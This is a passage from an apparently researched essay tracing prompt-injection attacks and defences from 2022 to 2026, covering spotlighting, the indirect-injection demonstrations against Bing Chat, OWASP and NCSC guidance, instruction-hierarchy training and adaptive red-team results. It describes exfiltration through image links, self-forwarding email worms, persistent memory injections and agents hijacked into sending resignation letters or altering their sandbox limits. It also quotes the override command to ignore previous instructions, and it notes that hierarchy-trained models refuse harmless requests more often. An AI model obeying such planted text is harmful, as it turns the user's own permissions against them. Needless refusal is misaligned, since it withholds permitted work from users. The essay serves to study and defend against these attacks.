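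Spotlighting's developers admitted that they did not clearly understand why it works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which tested inserting markers into emails every eight characters, suggests that the markers work mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection. It predicts that the method will do poorly against attacks in some languages. If so, spotlighting works more by garbling familiar attacks than by telling the model who wrote the text. This would fit with Ye and colleagues' finding that role tags have little effect on how a model classifies a passage.

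### Attacks designed for the defence

The 2024 tests used fixed attacks. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a later public competition in which attackers could adapt theirs, run by researchers from Microsoft and elsewhere from December 2024 to February 2025. Participants emailed a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message without its user's permission. They knew how each defence worked but not the exact markers, and they could try as often as they liked, with feedback each time. At the hardest level, they had to extract a profit forecast from another email. With GPT-4o-mini protected by spotlighting, 52.9 percent of the teams that tried this eventually succeeded.

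That figure counts teams rather than attempts, so it cannot be compared with the percentages from 2024. Fewer than 1 percent of all submissions in this phase succeeded, but a persistent attacker still had a good chance of getting through. A second model prompted to look for injections worked better than spotlighting at the same level, although 31.8 percent of teams beat it. With all the defences combined, 16.6 percent of teams still got through. In a later phase, nobody got past the full set of strengthened defences on GPT-4o-mini. These included defensive wording and delimiters, but the organisers had changed several defences at once and could not say how much each had contributed.

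Spotlighting seemed to do much better with Phi-3, a smaller Microsoft model, when the input contained many emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect this was because Phi-3 could not process the formatting. The same problem may explain the results of encoding on GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Defences based on prompt wording did worse against automated attacks. *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) reported that delimiters, warnings and reminders "consistently fail". In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) got past each of the eight defences they tested more than half the time, though on small open models whose internal workings they could use to design the attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that spotlighting and reminders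 stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks but almost none of the attacks tailored to those defences.

### A careless prompt

Developers still use these techniques in 2026, partly for reasons unrelated to security. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (2026) reports that repeating the task after the data improved results even without an attack, especially when the model had to read an account's full tweet history. Some models now depend on marked roles. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on a successor format called harmony and warns that they will not work correctly without it. *PARSE* rates spotlighting as a free and effective defence against obvious injections, but of no help when the attack reads like the rest of the document.

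Prompt hygiene shifted responsibility for preventing injection from OpenAI to its customers. In 2022 Willison and Preamble had looked to OpenAI for a fix, but the 2023 course taught customers to supply one themselves. On this view, a successful injection meant that the application developer had written a careless prompt and should write a better one. In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI still asks developers to test their applications against hostile input, which is fair, since they know best what those applications read. But testing can show only that a prompt has failed, not whether another wording would have worked, and there is always another wording to try. OpenAI's own remedy for weak system messages in 2023 was more model training, which its customers could not do.

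## 2023: instructions hidden in outside content make it a recognised security risk

In 2022, the attacker in a prompt injection was usually a user of the application, and the victim was the company that ran it. This changed within months of ChatGPT's release that November. Microsoft connected Bing Chat to its search engine, and OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use other companies' services. A model could now read a web page its user had never seen and act with that user's permissions, so an attacker could target the user by putting instructions in the page.

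### Attacks on Bing Chat and a mock assistant

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named this indirect prompt injection and classified the harm it could do. They published the first version in February 2023 and added tests on GPT-4 after its release in March. In their threat model, the attacker might put the injected text on a website and use search-engine tricks to get it found, add it to a code package's documentation, or email it to the victim. The target could be everyone who searches for a topic, or one person whose assistant reads email.

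The researchers built chat assistants on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, and gave them tools for searching, opening web pages, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and keeping notes. The tools returned prepared content, so no attack reached a real mailbox or website. They also attacked Bing Chat, a finished product. They put the instructions in invisible comments in web pages stored on their own computers, so that strangers would not retrieve them, and Bing Chat read the pages through a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. They also tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types.

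| Kind of harm | One demonstration | System |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The chatbot coaxed a user into giving his name, then offered a link that would pass it to the attacker | Bing Chat |
| Fraud | The chatbot announced that the user had won a gift card and had to verify an account | Bing Chat |
| Malware | The assistant forwarded the malicious email to the user's contacts, whose own assistants might do the same | Mock assistant |
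| Intrusion | The assistant saved the injection in its notes and followed it again in a later session | Mock assistant |
| Manipulated content | The chatbot denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize | Bing Chat |
| Loss of service | The chatbot worked through pointless background tasks until it timed out | Bing Chat |

Bing Chat ended a conversation if its user typed a jailbreak, but the same kind of text worked when it came from a web page. Microsoft apparently filtered what users typed and what the model replied, but not what the model retrieved. The injected instruction usually stayed in effect for the rest of the conversation.

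The attacker did not have to plan that conversation. In the information-gathering test, the injected prompt instructed Bing Chat to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but didn't specify how. One of the researchers, playing the user, asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered and asked whether he had plans. When he said he was a journalist, it asked whether he wrote under his real name.

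These demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible, but Greshake and colleagues reported no success rates, because the outcome of a long conversation depends on what the user asks and believes. They did not test the attacks on outside users, and they admitted that some of the chatbot's attempts at deception were blatant. The injections against Copilot were much less effective inside larger programs. But many of the attacks worked on the first attempt, and the researchers left their spelling mistakes in to show how little skill was involved.

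### Retrieved text as untrusted code

Greshake and colleagues argued that a model processing untrusted text it has retrieved is analogous to a computer "executing arbitrary code". Arbitrary code execution is among the most serious outcomes of an attack because it lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. An assistant with tools may choose its next action because of a sentence in an email, whereas an ordinary email program displays the message without following any instructions in it.

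The researchers supported the analogy by reproducing familiar kinds of malicious software with plain sentences. The email that forwarded itself behaved like a computer worm. Another injection made an assistant act like a hijacked computer, fetching new instructions from a mock server before answering each request. A third was short enough to go unnoticed in a long encyclopaedia article and served only to make the assistant look up a longer injection.

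The analogy with malicious code is imperfect, since a processor executes every valid instruction it receives, whereas a model may ignore an injected sentence. An injection can do no more than the assistant's tools allow, which makes the assistant another confused deputy. But an attacker could give Bing Chat just a goal, without specifying each step as malicious code must.

Greshake and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft, but called it "a grey area" whether they had found a new vulnerability, since everyone already knew that prompts could redirect a model. Preamble had kept quiet for months in 2022 while it waited for a fix. Greshake and colleagues didn't expect a clear-cut one, so they published to make sure users and companies at least knew of the risk.

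They could not test ChatGPT's plugins because they had no access to them. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, tested them that year and wrote about it on his blog, Embrace The Red. He called one attack cross-plugin request forgery, after an older attack in which a hostile website makes a visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended. In Rehberger's version, text that ChatGPT reads through one plugin causes it to use another, with the user's permissions. He traced one such attack from the injected text to the user's private data. The danger came from using the plugins together, even if each one worked as designed. Willison later made the same complaint about the Model Context Protocol.

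### OWASP puts it first

OWASP (2023) published its first list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models on 1 August 2023 and ranked prompt injection first. A team of nearly 500 people had proposed 43 threats and voted in several rounds to choose ten. The ranking therefore reflected what practitioners feared most, and OWASP did not yet have enough recorded incidents to check it against.

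In the revised version that OWASP (2023) issued on 16 October, the entry cites Rehberger as well as Greshake and colleagues. In several of its examples, the victim is an ordinary user. In one, the user asks for a summary of a web page, and text on the page makes the model delete the user's emails through a plugin. In another, the page makes the model add an image to its answer. The image's web address contains a summary of the conversation, which the user's browser sends to the attacker when it tries to load the image. Security researchers call this kind of data theft exfiltration.

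OWASP conceded that there was "no fool-proof prevention within the LLM", because models do not separate instructions from external data. It gave developers these measures to limit the harm:

- Give the model its own credentials, with only the permissions that its task requires.
- Ask the user to approve sensitive actions, such as sending or deleting email.
- Separate and label untrusted content, for instance with ChatML.
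- Treat the model as an untrusted user of the systems it connects to.
- Check its inputs and outputs from time to time, which OWASP said would reveal weaknesses without mitigating them.

These measures differ in how much they depend on the model. Labelling works only if the model follows the labels. Restricting permissions works whatever the model reads, because an assistant without permission to delete emails cannot delete them. User approval can also depend on the model. OWASP warned that a compromised model may hide or alter information before the user sees it, so a user who relies on the model's description of an action may approve the wrong one.

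### The NCSC's bank assistant

The NCSC published two blog posts on the security of language models that August. In *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, published on 30 August, David C imagined a bank whose assistant answers questions about customers' accounts and carries out their instructions. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with an injection hidden in the reference field. When the customer later asks whether she is spending more this month, the assistant reads through her transactions, reaches the hidden text and sends her money to the attacker. Because she asked an ordinary question, nothing in her behaviour could have warned her or the bank.

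In its other post, the agency still treated the user as the attacker rather than the victim. According to Professional Security, the post defined prompt injection as an input that "a user creates" to make a model behave in an unintended way.

Prompt injection was still usually compared to SQL injection, the older attack on databases. The security company Malwarebytes covered the warning on its ThreatDown site under the headline *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*. David C made the comparison more cautiously. He described SQL injection as a well-known problem that engineers now see far less often, and wrote that they generally understand such classical attacks and how to solve them. But he thought prompt injection might be "an inherent issue" with the technology, and he knew of no certain mitigation. He suggested that testers might need methods closer to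 social engineering, the manipulation of people, to find out whether a model could be made to ignore its instructions.

His main advice was to design a system so that its owner could accept the worst thing it was permitted to do. If the bank's assistant can read transactions but cannot make payments, the hidden text may cause it to give a false answer about the customer's spending, but not to move her money. The Record reports that the NCSC thought organisations had to design the whole system with security in mind because such attacks were so hard to detect and mitigate.

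David C also compared language models to software "in beta", released for testing before it is finished. He hoped that organisations would not let a beta product make transactions for customers. This was sensible advice for 2023, but the comparison suggests that a finished version will arrive and deserve more trust. If prompt injection is inherent in the technology, as he thought possible, a bank could wait years and still have to decide whether to let a vulnerable model make transactions.

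### The 2025 and 2026 lists

OWASP kept prompt injection in first place in its 2025 edition, released on 18 November 2024, but changed its explanation. In 2023 it had blamed the mixing of instructions with data. It now cited the "stochastic influence", or element of chance, in how models work, and said it was "unclear" whether any foolproof prevention exists. This is a less useful account of the cause, because Greshake and colleagues had run their mock assistants at the setting that removes random choice from the model's output, and the injections still worked. Chance may still help to explain why a defence works one day and fails the next.

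The 2025 entry also added instructions hidden in images. The next edition, published in early August 2026, extended this to audio and video. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, the 2026 edition also covers injections that persist in a model's memory and the wider damage possible when the model can act as an agent. Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated persistence in 2023 with a simulated memory. By 2026, developers were building agents with real memories and permissions.

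For the first time, OWASP also compared its contributors' votes with recorded incidents. It collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The votes made up three-quarters of the weight in the ranking. On the incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP as explaining that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

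This may be true, but the count cannot confirm it, because attacks that are rare, that victims never notice, or that a database records only as data leaks would produce the same low number. Invicti goes further than OWASP's quoted explanation and concludes that the defences are working, but there is evidence that some products had hardly any. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, discusses an essay in which Rehberger warns that organisations confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Rehberger had good reason for this warning, having published a report a day in August 2025 on flaws in AI products, including ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and Google's coding agent Jules. According to Willison, he found that Devin, another coding agent, had no protection against injected commands.

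OWASP's advice changed more in emphasis than in content. In 2023 it had already recommended limited permissions and human approval to reduce the impact of an attack. In 2026 it advised designing systems on the assumption that an attack is likely to succeed. "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled", OWASP wrote, in a passage that Invicti quotes. Excessive agency, the risk of giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from eighth place in 2023 to sixth in 2025 and third in 2026. In OWASP's announcement (2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, called for "enforceable controls" on what these systems can access, decide and do.

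### A weakness the application developer cannot repair

In 2023, OWASP and the NCSC treated prompt injection as a vulnerability of applications. They expected application developers to limit what the model could do, and the organisations that deployed it to decide whether they could accept the remaining risk. None of OWASP's five measures required anything of the company that had trained the model. This division of work partly reflects their audiences. OWASP wrote its list for people who build applications and plugins, and the NCSC's David C wrote for organisations that were adding language models to their services.

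This approach was practical because application developers could act at once, without waiting for a better model, and they alone decided which tools to connect. In April 2023 Willison had already proposed a two-model design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that controls the tools. In December 2025 David C, writing for the NCSC, likewise advised organisations to reduce the risk and its impact instead of hoping for a fix.

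The objection is that these parties cannot repair the fault itself, whereas a programmer can repair SQL injection with a parameterised query. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for the security company Pillar Security, similarly called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem at a conference in June 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026).

Fogel also described failures in the controls around the model. In some attacks, a list of pre-approved commands already included every command the attacker needed. In others, the agent's output changed the limits of the sandbox meant to confine it. Application developers can correct these faults, for example by shortening the list or putting the sandbox's settings out of the agent's reach, but they would have to keep finding new ones for as long as the model remained easy to deceive. Schneier (2026),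 in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, quotes a prediction that defence will remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models achieve genuine perception of roles. Greshake and colleagues had made the same comparison in 2023 about fixing jailbreaks.

The objection is strongest where the harm comes from what the model writes. Restricting permissions can stop the bank's assistant from sending money, but it would not have stopped Bing Chat from denying Einstein's Nobel Prize. An email assistant that can only write summaries could still tell the office worker that a delivery is coming on Friday when the supplier wrote Thursday. The developer cannot remove that permission, because summarising is the assistant's whole purpose. A person could check each summary against the original email, but would then hardly need the assistant. Otherwise the developer depends on a model that is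 harder to mislead, and only a model developer can train one.

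## 2024 to 2026: training models to rank instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, published in April 2024, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI traced prompt injection, jailbreaking and the theft of system prompts to one weakness: models often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's instructions. They compared this to a computer on which every program runs with the operating system's privileges. To make models harder to mislead, they described how to train them to follow an instruction hierarchy. The hierarchy ranks message sources by authority, and the model learns to respect that ranking when instructions conflict.

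Branch and colleagues had called for training as a defense against prompt injection in 2022, and Sandoval's group had tried it on the smaller versions of GPT-3. But OpenAI could train the models that its customers used. Training a model benefits every application built on it, whereas a warning in a prompt protects only one application.

### How OpenAI taught the ranking

Wallace and colleagues ranked the system message highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own output and then tool outputs. They wanted the model to follow lower-level instructions when these were compatible with higher-level ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should agree when a customer asks it to speak Spanish, because that doesn't conflict with selling cars. It should not agree to sell a car for a dollar, and it should not explain an equation from fluid mechanics, which has nothing to do with its job.

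For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts (the poem, the language and the length). They distributed the parts among the levels and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the developer. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as it would have without the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it could not sensibly continue.

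For tasks such as translating or summarising, the researchers counted every instruction in the text as conflicting. To collect correct answers, they added a warning to the system message telling the model to treat such instructions as part of the data. They discarded the cases in which the injection still worked, so the warning could produce good training examples even if it worked only some of the time. They then trained the model on the remaining answers with the warning removed.

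For web browsing, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and is rewarded for those that succeed. They rewarded an attacking model for planting instructions in search results that confused the target model. They then trained the target to ignore the planted text and give its original answer.

Wallace and colleagues tested the method by comparing a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on the hierarchy examples with one trained without them. They reported that robustness rose by up to 63 percent, and by up to 34 percent on types of attack left out of the training, including injections through tools other than the browser. Training also worked far better than describing the ranking in the system message. But the hierarchy-trained model more often refused harmless requests that resembled attacks. The test attacks came from fixed collections, and the researchers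 thought their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

OpenAI sounded more confident when it released GPT-4o mini, the first model to use the method, in July 2024. In an interview reproduced by TechYes, the interviewer asked Olivier Godement, who led OpenAI's API product, whether the method would stop the familiar command to ignore all previous instructions. He replied, "That's exactly it". Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) found in *SecAlign* that this command succeeded against GPT-4o mini only 1 percent of the time, but they could not try their strongest attacks, which need access to a model's internals.

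### Authority in the Model Spec

OpenAI also published the ranking as a rule in its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company intends its models to behave and resolves conflicts through a "chain of command". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 edition, gives the order as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. The platform level holds OpenAI's own rules, which now rank above those of the companies that build on its models.

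By default, the Model Spec gives no authority to quoted text, file attachments or the output of tools. A model should treat any instructions in them as information. In the leek soup example, it may tell the office worker that the supplier's email contains an odd request, but it should not add the recipe.

A ranking alone would not settle that case. In an OpenAI paper on a later training method, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of source i, counting down from the highest rank. Then

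Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Each source can narrow the options left open by the sources above it but cannot overrule them. Applied literally, this rule would allow the supplier's request, because a summary followed by a recipe meets both the worker's request and the one in the email. To exclude the recipe, the model has to read "summarise" as "summarise and do nothing else", or treat the email as having no authority to add requirements. Wallace and colleagues took the first approach when they classed unrelated requests as conflicting, while the Model Spec takes the second.

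Neither approach suits every task, because agents sometimes need to follow instructions that they find. A user may ask an agent to install a program by following the instructions on a web page. Wallace and colleagues accepted in principle that a model browsing for a basketball score should follow a page's instruction to click a link for the result. But they trained their model to ignore every instruction on a web page, and left the finer distinction for later. The Model Spec's rule applies "by default", which allows a user to grant authority to a page. The model then has to judge how much authority the user meant to grant, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement.

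Application developers still have to mark untrusted text for the model. In *Regarding the “untrusted_text blocks” Described in the Model Spec*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asks whether he has done this correctly. His test seemed to work, but it used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is older than the Model Spec, so the result is not evidence that OpenAI had trained its models to follow the spec's rule on untrusted text.

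### Separate channels and rejected answers

Chen, Piet and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to build something closer to the separate data field that Willison had wanted in 2022. They published their design in *StruQ* (2024), two months before OpenAI's paper. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) nevertheless credits OpenAI with the first training-based response.

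StruQ has two parts. Ordinary software receives the instruction and the data separately, joins them with reserved separators, and removes anything in the data that could imitate a separator. The model learns from examples, some with an extra instruction in the data, to obey only what comes before the data.

With StruQ, every handwritten attack on two open models, Llama and Mistral, succeeded less than 2 percent of the time. Automated attacks succeeded more often. On Llama, StruQ reduced the success rate of one method, which uses a language model to rewrite an attack repeatedly, from 97 to 9 percent. The rate for another, which uses the target model's internals to choose each token, fell only from 97 to 58 percent. The researchers called StruQ "not yet fully secure". It resembles a parameterised query in that an attacker cannot forge the separator, but it relies on the model having learned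 not to obey instructions that come after the separator.

StruQ's training examples showed the model a good answer but never a bad one. SecAlign, by several of the same researchers with colleagues at Meta, used both. Each SecAlign example contains an input with an injection, a preferred answer to the real instruction and a rejected answer to the injected one. The researchers could produce these examples automatically by taking an instruction from one ordinary training example and adding it to the data of another, since both instructions already had answers.

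Call the input x, the preferred answer y₁ and the rejected answer y₂. StruQ minimises −log p(y₁ | x), which falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely. SecAlign minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)] ).

Here π is the probability the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability the original model gave it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The result falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the original model and the rejected answer loses it. Training on good answers alone does little to suppress a particular bad one, because a model can write so many different texts. In the researchers' experiments on Llama-7B, the average log probability of the rejected answers fell to about −140 with StruQ and −300 with SecAlign.

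The SecAlign paper then reports its strongest automated attacks on two other models. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the attacks succeeded 97 percent of the time without a defence, 45 percent with StruQ and 8 percent with SecAlign. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rates were 89, 27 and 1 percent. SecAlign did not reduce the quality of ordinary answers. The tests counted an attack as successful if it made the model begin its reply with a chosen word, which is easy to count but very different from making an agent find a private file and send it to somebody.

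### Gemini and the trouble with fixed tests

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google DeepMind tested Gemini against an attacker who plants text in material the model retrieves. The attack succeeds if Gemini calls a function that would send the attacker private information, such as a passport number. Building a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10.

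To train Gemini 2.5, the researchers invented a wide range of conversations and used automated methods to find injections that worked in them. Like OpenAI, they used a warning in the prompt to get safe answers, then trained the model on those answers. They used the email function in training and kept the calendar function for testing.

The researchers first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing injections designed for Gemini 2.0. These injections had succeeded 92 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and succeeded 18 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5. The researchers then used the automated methods to design new attacks against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the success rate of the best injection each method found.

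| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (ordinary language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (ordinary language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random-looking tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate across the six comparisons fell from about 89 to 42 percent. Training stopped almost all the attacks that looked like gibberish, but was much less effective against those written in ordinary sentences. The researchers tested the model without the other safeguards in Google's products. They wrote that without the new attacks they would have "incorrectly concluded" that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it was.

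One result favours the older approach of wording the prompt. A warning after the retrieved text, telling the model not to reveal private information, held TAP's success rate on the calendar test to 10.8 percent with Gemini 2.0, far lower than the rate with Gemini 2.5 and no warning. Using Gemini 2.5 with the warning lowered the rate to 6.2 percent. But the warning also forbids disclosures that users may legitimately want, such as sending their own passport number to a travel agent. The researchers suspected that it suited their simple test and would do worse against more complicated attacks. They called training "necessary but not sufficient".

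The difference between 18 and 94.6 percent shows why testing against a fixed list of attacks can overstate safety. The list contains only known attacks, often ones that worked on an earlier model. If a developer trained the model on the same or similar attacks, it may have learned to recognise their wording without learning to disregard instructions in data. The score is also an average over the list, whereas an attacker can drop the attacks that fail and concentrate on those that work.

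In October 2025, Nasr and 13 colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations reported tests of twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. None of the twelve withstood attacks adapted to it, and at least nine failed more than 90 percent of the time. StruQ failed in every case tested. Meta SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, let through 2 percent of a fixed set of attacks but 96 percent of the adapted ones. In an online competition, more than 500 participants together beat every defence included.

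The defences still have some value despite these results. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power, and did not try to measure how much effort each defence would require from a less determined one. They allowed that detectors can still stop unsophisticated attacks. They also drew on a decade of research into a similar problem in image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks had failed. The only training that gave meaningful robustness created new attacks as the model learned, and it protected only against the kinds of attack it had used.

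### Training against an attacker that learns

By the end of 2025, OpenAI was applying this lesson to its browser, Atlas. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack the browser's agent. The attacking model proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions. The attacking model can then revise the injection and try again several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI hides the agent's reasoning from outsiders, which gives its own attacking model an advantage over outside attackers.

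When the attacking model finds a new kind of attack that works, OpenAI trains the agent against it, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. The company also uses records of the attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt. In one demonstration, the attacking model put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf. OpenAI used the attack to strengthen the agent, and says it had already given all Atlas users a newly trained version. It published no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much the training helped. OpenAI wrote in the same post that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

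Guo and colleagues' IH-Challenge, published in March 2026, describes three ways that training models to rank instructions could go wrong. A model might fail because the task was hard rather than because it obeyed the wrong source. If another model graded the answers, the model in training might learn to fool the grader. The model in training might also learn to score well by refusing everything.

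The researchers chose tasks simple enough for a short program to grade, such as never revealing a PIN or replying with a city from a list. An attacking model writes a lower-ranked message that conflicts with the task, tests it on the current version of the target and revises it within a fixed number of tries. The target then answers the finished message several times and earns a reward for each answer that satisfies the higher-ranked instruction. Because the attacking model tests its messages on the current target, the attacks get harder as the target improves. Some tasks only appear to involve a secret, and refusing them counts as a failure. When the researchers left those tasks out, the model's helpfulness score fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

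After they trained GPT-5-Mini in this way, it resisted 100 percent of the injections in OpenAI's internal test for agents, up from 44 percent. On the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2, the share rose from 88 to 91 percent. However, the internal test used a fixed list of injections, so the doubts from the Gemini study also apply to its perfect score.

A trial with human attackers is more informative. The researchers paid 127 people to try to make the model break its rules. They also offered a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task, to be split among those who succeeded. The attackers could revise their messages after each failure.

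| Model | Average attempts per assignment | Assignments that succeeded | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a second check on each answer | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The trained model resisted 99.6 percent of individual attempts, yet attackers succeeded in about one assignment in nine. Willison had described this problem in 2022, when he rejected defences that work 99 percent of the time. Training still made the attackers work harder and succeed less often. But the tasks were of the same kinds as those used in training, and simpler than taking over an agent through an email. When the researchers trained an automated attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate started low and gradually rose.

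The training made the model slightly less useful in conversation. Its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model, o1, in 66 percent of comparisons, down from 71 percent before training. The training also made prompt hygiene less useful. Repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the untrusted text had made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust with little loss of capability. After training, such additions brought small gains in robustness and larger losses in capability, and some made the model less robust.

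Other researchers have since modified the training method. The 2026 paper that credits OpenAI with the first training-based response extends the ranking to five levels and penalises violations according to their severity. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) runs short programs to produce both the preferred and the rejected answer, combining SecAlign's paired answers with IH-Challenge's automatic checking.

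### The developers' own figures

By July 2026, OpenAI had built a stronger attacking model called GPT-Red. The Decoder reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 percent of test scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers. It also took control of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, changed the prices and cancelled other customers' orders. OpenAI used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6, and keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases.

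An early version had found a direct injection that imitates the model's reasoning. According to The Hacker News (2026), such attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Their success against GPT-5.1 fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify a passage's source more by its style than by its tag.

On 3 August, OpenAI added further figures to the GPT-5.6 system card, which reports the model's safety tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct attacks. When attacks arrived through a tool or other outside content, their average success rate against Sol was 3.77 percent. The rate was 3.32 percent for Terra and 2.94 percent for Luna, two other versions of GPT-5.6.

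The 0.05 percent figure comes from tests against an attacker that OpenAI had also used to train the model, so it may not apply to attackers with other methods. The indirect figures matter more for an email assistant. At a rate of 3.77 percent, an attacker who sent 20 emails would have a better than even chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent.

Figures for a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, are less certain. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks in OpenAI's test of the instruction hierarchy, and 97.13 percent of attacks through outside content. Cross attributes the second figure to a blog's analysis of the system card, not to OpenAI.

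In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in 2026, the success rate of prompt injection attacks varied widely with the task and the number of attempts. According to SuperAlign, a site that quotes the results, 17.8 percent of attacks on an agent operating a computer through its graphical interface succeeded at the first attempt. With 200 attempts allowed, the rate was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with additional safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts, even without the safeguards.

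Willison reported in June 2026 on an informal contest in which people made 6,000 attempts by email to extract a secret from an assistant running on Opus 4.6. All of them failed. The assistant's prompt also contained rules against revealing secrets or acting on commands in emails, so the result cannot be credited to training alone. It is compatible with Anthropic's less encouraging figures for the same model, because reading email exposes an agent to fewer kinds of attack than operating a whole computer does.

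### What the model developer owed

Training made the model developer responsible for the fix again, as in 2022. When OpenAI improves the Atlas agent, its users get the improvement automatically. Application developers still have a smaller responsibility. Wallace and colleagues advised them to put their own instructions in the system message and outside text in a separate message, because a model cannot apply the ranking correctly if the application mislabels the sources.

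Under this arrangement, application developers have to rely on the model developer's claims. The company that trains a model usually also chooses the attacks, runs the tests and decides which results to publish. Figures from different companies are hard to compare because the companies use different attacks and tasks.

Unlike a programmer who parameterises a database query, a model developer has no obvious point at which they have done enough. They can only report that attacks succeed less often than before, and a better attacker can raise the success rate again without any change to the model. Willison accepts that training has made attacks much harder, but he still advises against deploying a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

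## 2023 to 2026: designing systems that limit what a deceived model can do

A developer who follows Willison's advice assumes that an injection will sometimes work and uses ordinary software to limit the damage, much as OWASP and the NCSC advised. This approach doesn't require making the model harder to deceive, unlike training, which reduces the number of attacks that succeed.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) aim to make it "impossible" for untrusted text, once an agent has read it, to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. The agent's answers must be safe too, since a link in an answer can carry private data to an attacker. People usually want an agent to read something and then act on it, so designers have looked for ways to separate reading from acting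 while keeping the agent useful.

### Willison's two models

In April 2023, Willison wanted an assistant that could take the action items from a colleague's email and add them to his to-do list. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) asked what part of such an assistant a developer could responsibly build with existing models. He first argued that a model that reads untrusted content should have no power to take actions an attacker could abuse. If it also handles private data, he wrote, it should call only services that will not leak the data, and it should produce no outbound links or images. He conceded that these rules seemed to exclude most of what people wanted to build.

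He therefore proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, runs the tools and stores their results under names such as $VAR1. If the office worker asks for a summary of the supplier's email, the system works like this:

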